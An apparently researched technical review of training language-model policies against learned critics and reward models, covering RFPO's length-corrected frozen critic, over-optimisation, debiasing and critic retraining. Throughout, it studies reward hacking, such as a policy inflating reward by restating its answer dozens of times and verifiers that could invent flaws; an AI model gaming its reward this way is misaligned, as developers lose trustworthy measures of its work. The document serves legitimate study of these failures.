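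To test whether a cut-off was enough without the offsets, Li and colleagues trained a policy with a reward of 1 for any raw score above 0.6. Over 100 steps, responses became 20% shorter and accuracy fell by 4 points. This is probably because correct responses near the token limit score only 0.61 on average, so many of them miss the cut-off, and the policy can get more of its correct responses above it by writing less. With both the offsets and the cut-off, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all three label-free runs.

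### Training on the corrected score without a cut-off

Four more runs used the score directly as the reward but differed in how much of the length correction they applied. One applied no offsets, two applied offsets that stayed constant beyond a certain length, and one applied them in full. Li and colleagues measured the strength of each correction by comparing the spread of the offsets within a group of eight responses to the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses, which was 0.256. The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

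| Strength of correction | Steps | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in response length | Responses cut off at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% | 26% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% | 97% |

A weak correction still rewarded the policy for writing less, while a strong one rewarded it for writing more. Three of the four runs ended with lower accuracy than the starting policy, though their final accuracies aren't strictly comparable because the runs differ in length.

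The peak of 29.2% is the highest AIME 2026 score in the study. Supervised PPO, trained on true labels, peaked at 25.0%. Each evaluation covers 30 problems with eight attempts each, so scores are noisy, and the highest of many will overstate the policy's accuracy. After an adjustment for this effect, the peak is 25.7%, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the runs with a cut-off. A fifth run, which used the full offsets with GRPO's group baseline, peaked at 28.3% and then fell to 15.8%. Both the early gain and the later loss therefore appear to be real. Raw scores contain information that a cut-off discards, and the policy benefited from it for about 100 steps.

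### A decline that accepted errors don't explain

Li and colleagues inspected 256 training responses at several points in this run. The results don't fit the explanation that the fall from 29.2% to 16.2% happened because the policy found wrong answers that the critic scored highly. Average validation accuracy peaked at step 110.

| | Step 1 | Step 110 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training problems | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
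| Times a response states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Responses that never finish their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Critic's average raw score minus accuracy | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

Accuracy on the training problems ended above where it began, and the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate for all 257 steps. If the policy had come to produce mostly wrong answers that the critic accepted, accuracy would have collapsed while the scores stayed high. Counting only the final boxed answer changed accuracy by at most 5.1 points, so the policy wasn't exploiting the answer checker.

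The rise from 43.0% to 49.6% is not solid evidence of improvement. Each figure comes from 256 responses and has a standard error of about three points. The same starting policy also solved about 52% of the problems in full training batches, so the first sample was probably harder than average. But there is no sign of a fall like the one on AIME.

Responses began restating their answer repeatedly. By step 250 a typical response gave its answer 68 times and ran into the token limit. The correction may have caused this. In this run the offsets went from +0.108 for the shortest responses to −0.129 for the longest, so a response that went from shortest to longest with no change in its raw score would gain 0.237 in reward, nearly as much as the average gap between a wrong answer and a right one. The offsets were meant to compensate long responses for the lower scores that the critic gave them.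 If a policy can add length without lowering its raw score, for instance by repeating a finished answer, it receives that compensation anyway. This would also explain why the raw score didn't reveal the problem, since the extra reward came from the offsets.

The cause of the drop in held-out accuracy is less clear. The policy may have learned to settle on an answer early and then repeat it. This would do little harm on training problems, which the policy had practised many times, but more harm on new and harder ones. Li and colleagues didn't test this. Across saved versions of the policy, the number of restatements correlated at −0.87 with held-out accuracy, compared with −0.51 for length, but these figures come from a single run. In the run with 16% strength, restatements barely rose.

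Checking a critic against true labels during training can miss this kind of failure. In this case, a check against labels for the training problems would have found nothing wrong, because the damage was visible only in accuracy on new problems.

The cut-off seems to prevent this failure. The deployed offsets were even stronger than those in the 56% run, at 91%, but once a response has cleared the cut-off, it gets no more reward for being longer.

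### Results with the complete correction

After 300 steps, Li and colleagues tested the policies on three sets of competition problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| Supervised PPO | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
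| RFPO with no labels | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

RFPO came within 0.7 points of supervised PPO, and a run with half its labels fell in between at 41.3%. But training on true labels improved the average by only 1.8 points, so there was little improvement for the critic to match. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a policy that went from never solving one of them to always solving it would raise its four-test average by 0.8 points, which is most of RFPO's total gain of 1.1. On AMC 2023, the RFPO policy scored below the starting policy. The table also covers only one of the three label-free runs.

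Over the last ten validation evaluations of each training run, RFPO averaged 22.1% on AIME 2026 and supervised PPO averaged 22.5%. On AMC 2023, RFPO averaged 72.3% and supervised PPO 74.7%, compared with 73.6% for the starting policy. RFPO was more likely to solve an AIME 2026 problem at least once in eight attempts, at 37.2% against 34.4% for supervised PPO.

The difference is clearer on the training problems, where supervised PPO raised its success rate from 52.2% to 55.8%, while the label-free runs went from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The critic's reward therefore produced roughly half of supervised PPO's improvement or less, even though the critic had been trained on these problems.

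These results are good evidence that a policy can train against a frozen critic for 300 steps without collapsing, unlike with many of the learned rewards in earlier experiments. They are weak evidence that a critic can train a policy as well as a verifier can, because the starting policy had already trained with labels for 700 steps and had little left to gain from more. A fairer test would start from a policy that training with true labels can still improve a lot.

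### How the cut-off drifted

The cut-off was fitted to the starting policy, and it became too lenient as the policy changed. At the start of the label-free runs, the share of responses that earned a reward was 0.5 to 1.0 points above the share that were correct. By step 300, the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points.

These figures put a lower limit on the number of accepted errors. The difference equals the share of responses wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so at least 4.5 to 5.4 of every 100 responses were wrongly accepted. With true accuracy at about 53.5%, that is at least 8% to 9% of rewarded responses. If wrongful rejections stayed at about 3 in 100, as in the calibration sample, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong was closer to 14%, compared with 6% at the start.

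Li and colleagues argue that the critic's ranking held steady and only the best cut-off changed. They applied the frozen critic to responses from different stages of training and found no significant trend in its AUC, while the best cut-off ranged from 0.33 to 0.64. If they are right, labelling a few hundred new responses and refitting the cut-off would be enough to fix the problem.

But their evidence for a steady ranking is weaker than it sounds. The measure appears to be overall AUC, so a fall in within-problem AUC could have gone unnoticed. The test also had little statistical power. For one of the two label-free runs they scored, the estimated trend was −0.006 per 100 steps, but the uncertainty allows for a fall of about 0.06 over 300 steps. That is larger than the decline that did reach significance, from 0.968 to 0.932, in the run that ended with responses restating their answers 68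 times.

The longest label-free run lasted 378 steps. In earlier experiments, some of the mathematical judges looked sound for 400 steps or more before their policies learned to fool them, so a slow drift at step 300 does not prove long-term stability.

### Where shorter token limits break the critic

Li and colleagues had the starting policy write responses under five token limits to find out how much unfinished work the critic can tolerate. The last column shows the results of applying the cut-off of 0.5215 to raw scores, without the length correction.

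| Token limit | Responses that finished | Accepted responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 68% |
| 5,120 | 74% | 90% |
| 8,192 | 94% | 90% |
| 12,288 | 97% | 89% |

The token limit made almost no difference at 5,120 tokens or above: the critic judged responses about as well when a quarter of them were unfinished as when nearly all had finished. Its judgement got worse quickly under shorter limits, and at 2,048 tokens a third of the responses it accepted were wrong.

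In a training run with the 1,024-token limit, the share of training problems solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3% because the policy learned to finish more of its answers within the limit. Validation accuracy, measured with a 12,288-token limit, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true success rate from the first step, so a small labelled sample would have revealed this overestimate before training began. This run used the raw score as the reward, so it doesn't show whether the full correction would have helped. It probably wouldn't have helped much, because so few of the accepted responses were correct.

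Training worked better with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half of the responses unfinished. Over 300 steps, RFPO averaged 47.6% on validation, compared with 46.6% for supervised PPO under the same limit and 48.3% for supervised PPO with 5,120 tokens. There was only one run of each, so RFPO's one-point lead under the same limit may be noise.

At this token limit, short and long responses with the same outcome still scored differently after Li and colleagues fitted new offsets. They had to manually multiply the offsets by 1.7 to remove the difference. The final rule agreed with the verifier on 90.6% of the new calibration sample. Changing the token limit therefore requires new labels and a check that the fitted offsets work.

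### The cost of preparing the critic

On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, 300 steps of supervised PPO took 388 GPU-hours, and RFPO took 107 fewer. Nearly all of the saving comes from not updating the critic, since that update took 151 of the 582 seconds in a supervised step. RFPO also used 9.4 gigabytes less memory on each GPU.

Preparing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, including validation. The same run also produced the starting policy, which supervised PPO needed as well, so not all of those hours should count against RFPO. If they did, RFPO would have to make the same saving almost nine times to recover them. The method makes most sense for a team that was going to run PPO anyway and would otherwise throw the critic away.

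The saving in labels is also smaller than it appears. A supervised run of 300 steps checks 307,200 responses, but training the critic had already required checking 563,200. In mathematics with known answers, each check takes almost no effort, so the saving would matter much more on truly unlabelled problems.

### Corrections that need no labels

Other researchers have corrected learned rewards after training, mostly in reward models that predict human preferences. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fitted a smooth curve to a reward model's average score at each length and subtracted the curve from the model's scores. This needs no labels and takes about 30 seconds of computing for 300,000 responses. Combined with a small fixed penalty for length, it improved the average accuracy of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.11 points. Policies trained on examples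 chosen with the corrected scores did better in comparisons adjusted for length, by about 9.5 points for one language model and 7 for another. The technique also worked on a preference for bulleted lists, with a smaller gain.

The method assumes that, on average, longer responses are neither better nor worse than shorter ones. This may be reasonable for a large and varied set of chat responses, but it is badly wrong for RFPO's data, where accuracy falls from 92% to 14% as length increases. Subtracting the whole trend would give every length the same average score. If the scores also had the same spread at every length, a cut-off that accepted 53.5% of all responses would accept 53.5% of those that hit the token limit, even though only 14% of that group are correct. Nearly three quarters of the accepted responses in that group would be errors. RFPO's offsets avoid this by using only 512 labels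 to separate the critic's length bias from the real fall in accuracy.

Pooling responses to different problems causes a second difficulty, because the correction can weaken the correlation between score and length across prompts without weakening it within each prompt. Only the trend within a prompt affects a choice among responses to that prompt, or a GRPO update. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on five reward models, each picking the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Across all prompts of a general chat benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but within single prompts the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On grade-school mathematics, all five reward models ended up favouring longer responses to the same question. Average accuracy there fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and the worst-affected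 model lost 3.6 points.

Fein and colleagues' own method changes the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes a score. They subtracted the average hidden state of short responses from that of long ones to get a direction that represents length, then removed that direction from every hidden state before computing the score. The average correlation between length and score within each mathematics question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from one old and weak reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Their length dependence was already slight and apparently did little harm when they only had to choose among existing responses. Training is a more demanding test because a policy can produce responses of lengths that were rare before.

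The study also found that several newer reward models penalise long answers. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and the models now sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists other ways to handle length during training, such as balancing the lengths in the data or giving the model separate outputs for length and quality and discarding the length output. These methods require training a new reward model, whereas a correction applied afterwards works on an existing critic.

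Some biases are hard to remove with simple methods. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction that represented agreement with the user, the reward models often became less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, because agreement and correctness overlapped too much for one direction to separate them.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked for several biases at once, including length, confidence, formatting and flattery. For each bias, they used labelled preference data to prepare a correction that changes only the reward model's final layer. Given a new dataset, the method picks the corrections for the features that most affect the scores on that dataset, using no further labels. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy by 7 to 18 points on three tests designed to expose such biases.

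They also used a corrected reward model to train two policies with GRPO, and another language model judged the results. For one policy, the original reward model increased the average response from 274 to 331 words and barely changed quality, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the corrected model, responses averaged 285 words and quality reached 4.53. For the other policy, the correction shortened responses but left quality the same. The automatic selection could be a problem for a critic of mathematical reasoning. Length strongly affects such a critic's scores, so the method would probably select length for correction, but it can't measure how much of that effect is justified without labels on the new problems.

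### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one bias can push a policy toward a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO on a preference reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran three penalty levels, including zero, with four random seeds each. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest one. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%. On trivia questions without answer options, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%.

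They explain this as a shift in what the policy exploits. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy pushed to be brief drops its caveats. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the lower accuracy, that the model had learned to think less before answering. The result for the strongest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. Whichever explanation is right, someone who measured only length would have judged the correction a success.

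Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases in which a correction produces identical results on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. After training, the correction is a clean success in the first case, a success that strengthens another bias in the second, a harmful substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. The cases differ only in the policy that training starts from. To tell them apart, a developer has to train a policy, or at least select responses, with the corrected reward and then measure both the true reward and the other biases. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence.

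By that standard, the RFPO experiments are better than most, because Li and colleagues trained policies on the corrected reward and measured accuracy on new problems. They also report how often responses restate their answers, but only for runs without a cut-off. There is one small sign that the complete correction also changed how the policy writes. After 300 steps, the label-free policy's median response to AIME and GPQA questions was 13% to 19% longer than under supervised PPO, with no consistent advantage in accuracy.

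## Retraining the critic as the policy changes

Recalibration rescales a frozen critic's scores but doesn't train the critic on the new kinds of response that the policy comes to write. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's preferences. The reward model trains on the initial policy's responses, most of which deserve low scores, so it becomes unreliable on the higher-scoring responses that appear later. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) lists the same drift away from the training data as one cause of over-optimisation in an agent trained against a fixed process reward model.

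The obvious remedy is to keep training the critic, in a loop:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Obtain or infer a label for each one.
3. Update the critic on the new examples, often together with the old ones.
4. Continue training the policy against the updated critic.

Early RLHF projects ran this loop with people labelling each new batch, which worked but was slow and expensive. Much of the later research is about getting the labels in step 2 more cheaply.

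### True labels and the critic's own labels

In the earlier example with three possible responses, the policy began with a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer that the critic scored at 1.0. A sample of 512 responses would contain about five copies of this error. Once training has raised the error's share to 52%, a new sample of 512 would contain about 267. If the trainer has true labels, each copy is evidence that the score should be 0. Training the policy to get high scores has therefore produced many examples of the critic's mistake, which retraining the critic can now correct.

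Retraining the critic with true labels corrects an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and the updated critic may have other flaws that the policy hasn't exploited yet. If the labels come from problems other than the unlabelled ones, they can correct only the kinds of mistake that the critic makes on both sets.

Suppose no true labels are available and the critic labels the responses itself, counting any score above 0.5 as correct. The overrated error already has a score of 1 and gets a label of 1, so its score doesn't change. The correct response moves from 0.9 towards 1 and the plainly wrong one from 0.1 towards 0. The critic becomes more confident but no more accurate. The circularity objection is that a critic trained on its own judgements can confirm its own mistakes in this way.

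The objection applies mainly to consistent mistakes. Suppose a critic scores 20 nearly identical correct solutions and happens to put one below the cut-off, so that 19 are labelled correct and one incorrect. If the critic can't tell them apart, the single score that best fits these labels is 0.95, so retraining raises the score of the mislabelled solution. Retraining a critic on its own labels can therefore smooth out random errors. But if the critic overrates a certain kind of wrong answer every time, its labels contain no evidence of the mistake, and correcting it takes outside information, such as a verifier's result, a person's grade, or a checking procedure that makes different mistakes from the critic.

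### Repeated rounds with true labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much retraining helps when reliable labels are available. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated the judgments of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new, much smaller reward model was trained on the labels. Each round ended with 6,000 PPO steps, which trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the new reward model.

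Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence, as long as the policy had restarted from its original weights each round.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but it gave the reward model more data as well as newer data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. A reward model trained on only the latest labels also did much better than the first-round model, with no more data. Fresh responses therefore seem to help even when the amount of data doesn't increase.

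The policy's starting point also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new labels. A better reward model apparently can't always repair a policy that has already over-optimised. Someone who retrains a critic after noticing a collapse should probably also return to an earlier policy.

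PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), retrains at every step. A verifier grades the current rollouts, and the grades train a process reward model. The reward for each token is

r(yₜ) = β · log(π_φ(yₜ | y<t) / π_ref(yₜ | y<t)),

where π_φ is the reward model, itself a language model, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. Only the sum over the whole response has to match the verifier's grade, so nobody has to label individual steps. An updated reward model led to better results than one trained in advance and held fixed. But PRIME needs a verifier for every response and keeps the true outcome in the advantage, so it can't be used on unlabelled problems.

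Frequent retraining doesn't guarantee stability either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates updates of the reward model and the policy, using fresh choices from a simulated human. Earlier algorithms of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal prevented the collapse. The change didn't give the reward model any new information, so at least some of these collapses had a cause other than outdated scores.

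Retraining would also cost RFPO most of its computational saving.

### Training two models together

Several methods train the critic alongside the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model together. When a rule-based verifier accepts a response, Cooper treats it as a reliable correct example, and a separate language model generates wrong responses for contrast. *RL Tango* alternates reinforcement learning updates between a model that writes solutions and a model that verifies them. Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *URPO*, use one model for both jobs, arguing that a frozen reward model limits how far the policy can improve. Sharing a model is simpler, but the writer and the judge may be more likely to miss the same errors.

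Training the policy and critic together makes progress harder to measure, since the average reward may rise because the policy has improved or because the critic now gives higher scores to work of the same quality. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for AI agents that use software tools, avoids this problem by repairing its reward only between uses. It tests the reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the new version still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes it until the next round.

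All these methods need some source of labels. When only some of the data is labelled, a system can update the judge on that part and use it on the rest. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this at every training step, with a judge that scores written critiques. The judge first trains on critiques from the human-labelled data, which adapts it to the policy's current writing, and then scores critiques from the unlabelled data.

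### Kimi K2: learning from checkable tasks

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, applies a similar idea across different kinds of task. In mathematics, logic and coding, programs and reference answers supply the reward. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 judges its own responses, comparing two at a time against written criteria. Its developers call the model in this role a critic, though it is not a value model.

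The critic first learns from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating it on the policy's current responses to tasks where success can be checked. They expect the improvement to carry over to tasks that can't be checked, and describe the process as recalibrating the critic as the policy changes.

The outside information therefore consists of verifier results on other tasks, the preference data and the criteria. Verifier results can correct errors that the judge makes on both verifiable and unlabelled tasks. For example, if the judge tends to accept a confident explanation with a false step in it, mathematics problems will expose the error, but they can't teach the judge what makes a story dull.

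The criteria cover some of what the verifier misses. The general ones are clarity, engaging conversation and objectivity, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Two rules target reward hacking by barring responses that open with praise for the user or the question, or that explain why they are good responses. But the developers acknowledge that their criteria may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, because they discourage disclaimers and hedging. More training on checkable tasks won't remove this bias if the judge applies the criteria correctly.

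Kimi K2 won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where another language model picks the better response. But this result reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much retraining the judge helped compared with keeping it frozen.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: spending more effort on labels

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) retrained a judge of written mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. Proofs scored 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed.

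They then used GRPO to train a verifier that writes an analysis of a proof and scores the proof. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's, provided that the analysis followed the required format. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. To prevent this, mathematicians graded some of the analyses too, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the verifier was trained on the meta-verifier's ratings, part of that improvement could be over-optimisation.

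The verifier next supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The second part depends on how closely the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. Suppose that rating is always 1. A worthless proof then earns 0.24 if the model scores it as worthless and 0 if the model scores it as perfect. This rewards honest scoring only when the verifier is right. If the verifier mistakenly gives a flawed proof full marks, the model earns 1 for scoring it as perfect and 0.76 for scoring it as worthless.

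As the proof writer improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label.
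4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the label is 1. Any remaining proofs go to a mathematician or are left out.

This procedure can produce better labels than the verifier's usual judgement because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If the verifier finds a particular flaw in one analysis out of five, 16 independent analyses would all miss it only 2.8% of the time. Retraining on the combined result teaches the verifier to find in one analysis flaws that previously took several to find.

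The circularity objection still applies to flaws that the verifier can never detect, because more attempts don't help with them. The verifier would approve a proof with such a flaw in every analysis, the label would be 1, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. The proof writer might well make the same mistake, since each round starts it from the verifier's weights.

The mathematicians' grades originally protected against it, but automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with experts, though they don't give a figure.

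Mathematicians' grades for the finished system's best proofs are the strongest evidence that the verifier remained sound. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the highest human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. The system could hardly have achieved these results if its verifier had become very inaccurate. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare the final verifier with one frozen before the automatic rounds, so the benefit of those rounds is unknown.

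### SAVE: using a prompt's value to relabel responses

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, retrain a preference reward model without any new outside labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. This is the prompt's value, V(x), which is also what a PPO critic estimates before a response begins. The difference between a response's score and this value,

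a(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x),

decides its label. SAVE treats responses with a positive difference as good and those with a negative difference as bad. Early in training it ignores responses close to the value, and it gradually admits them later. It also skips a prompt if all the remaining responses fall on the same side. The reward model then learns to move good responses above the value and bad ones below it, while the value output learns to match the group's actual average.

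The labels still come from the reward model's own scores. Under the loss function, if two responses labelled good score 3 and 1 and the prompt's value is 0, the update lowers the first score and raises the second. SAVE can therefore moderate extreme scores. But if each response had its own adjustable score and the value stayed fixed, no response could cross from good to bad, so a wrong answer scored above the value would stay above it.

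Wang and colleagues argue that training the policy naturally produces responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses. They assume in their proof that the loss is sensitive to the reward model's errors. The circularity objection is that this assumption may not hold, because a response that the reward model confidently overrates can add very little to a loss based on the model's own labels.

They tested a reward model with three billion parameters on six standard benchmarks, using responses from two different policies. The figures are average accuracies.

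| Training of the reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE without the gradual filter | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Highest-scoring response against the lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Group's average in place of the learned value | 69.0% | 68.6% |

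SAVE improved the reward model slightly. The improvement was smaller when the policy was frozen, which suggests that responses from a changing policy are useful. On the benchmark that tests correctness, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.5 points.

The drop to about 69% shows that self-labelling can be fragile. A likely reason is that some responses always score below their group's average, so the reward model had to treat them as bad even when every response was good. The learned value depends only on the prompt, so every response in a group can score above it, and SAVE then discards the group.

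When Wang and colleagues trained a new Qwen3-4B policy with the improved reward model, its win rate on Arena-Hard was 33.9%, compared with 30.2% when trained with the original reward model and 31.9% before training. Language models judged these comparisons, so the win rates are limited evidence about correctness. The experiments therefore support modest self-improvement in an already good reward model, but they don't show that SAVE can correct a bias the policy has learned to exploit.

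### RLAC: checking the critic's objections

*RLAC* (2025) uses outside information at every step. Its critic is a language model that reads a response and names one specific thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator checks the claim by consulting Wikipedia or running the program on that input. The critic gets the reward if the claim is correct, and otherwise the policy does. Both models train on the results.

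The critic can't benefit from inventing a flaw, because the validator would reject it. But the critic can still miss a real flaw, and then the policy earns a reward for a response that contains an error. Retraining keeps the critic looking for the errors that the current policy makes.

The method also needs fewer validator calls than checking every fact. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with 76,800 calls. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 calls.

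Two further experiments, with a four-billion-parameter model, separate the effects of the validator and of retraining the critic.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Validator's verdicts replaced with random ones | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Real validator, frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Real validator, retrained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

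When the validator's verdicts were random, training the two models against each other produced no improvement, so the validator was essential. The case for retraining the critic is less clear. A frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts than a retrained one, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. With a retrained critic, the policy wrote more correct facts than it had before training.

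In programming, a frozen critic became easier to evade. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the one trained against the retrained critic. That is a difference of only two problems out of 164, so the falling detection rate is better evidence for retraining than the final scores. It also shows that a validator with accurate verdicts isn't enough if the critic keeps proposing tests that miss the policy's errors.

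## Baselines and limits on how far the policy moves

Retraining improves the critic, while other safeguards change only how training uses its scores. They compare each score with a baseline or limit how far the policy can move.

### What a baseline can cancel

For one problem, let π(y) be the probability of a response y, s(y) its score, and b a baseline that doesn't depend on y. The policy gradient is the average of (s(y) − b)∇log π(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The baseline contributes

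E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y)

= b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The first line uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A baseline of any value therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A group's mean depends slightly on the response, because it includes the response's own score, but with n independent responses this only multiplies the expected gradient by (n − 1)/n.

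A baseline reduces noise. If every response scores between 0.9 and 1, an update without a baseline makes every sampled response more likely, even the worst. This effect cancels only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 0.95 immediately gives the weaker responses a negative advantage.

Subtracting the group's mean also cancels some of the critic's errors. Suppose a critic scores four responses to one problem accurately, then with every score 0.2 too high, and then with only response C's score too high, by 0.4.

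| Response | Accurate score | Advantage | All 0.2 too high | Advantage | Only C too high | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.8 | +0.35 | 1.0 | +0.35 | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| B, correct | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| C, wrong | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| D, wrong | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.1 | −0.45 |

A baseline can remove noise and any error that all the responses to a problem share, so the constant error disappears. But when only C is overrated, the average error is 0.1, so subtracting the mean still leaves C 0.3 too high, and training favours C over the correct response B. No other baseline would correct this ranking, because subtracting the same number from both scores keeps C ahead.

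Even an error shared by every score can still affect the rewards if a cut-off is applied before the baseline, as in RFPO. With accurate scores and a cut-off of 0.45, only A and B earn rewards. Raising every score by 0.2 lifts C to 0.5, so C earns the same reward as the two correct responses.

### One network as both reward and baseline

RFPO's frozen critic supplies both parts of the advantage. At token t, before Li and colleagues standardise the advantages across the batch, it is

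A_t = r̂ − V(x, y≤t),

where r̂ is the binary reward for the whole response and V is the critic's prediction at that point. The proof above applies to each token separately, as long as the prediction comes before the token it helps to judge. An out-of-date prediction therefore adds noise but no bias.

Using the critic as both reward and baseline gives little protection against wrong responses that it accepts. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 near the start of a wrong response and 0.95 at the end. The response clears the cut-off and earns 1, so its early tokens get an advantage of 0.5 and its last ones 0.05. The critic's misplaced confidence shrinks the advantage of the last tokens but never makes it negative, and a correct response with the same predictions would get the same advantages. Since the critic's early predictions mostly reflect how hard the problem is, the baseline for early tokens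 is close to what a group average would give.

Li and colleagues also tried a group-relative variant, which replaced the critic's baseline with the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. It used the length-corrected score without a cut-off, at the 56% strength that had already led one policy to restate its answers until it ran out of tokens. The variant failed in the same way but sooner, with more than 90% of its rollouts hitting the token limit from step 150, instead of step 231 with the critic's baseline. Its validation accuracy also peaked earlier, at step 40 instead of step 110.

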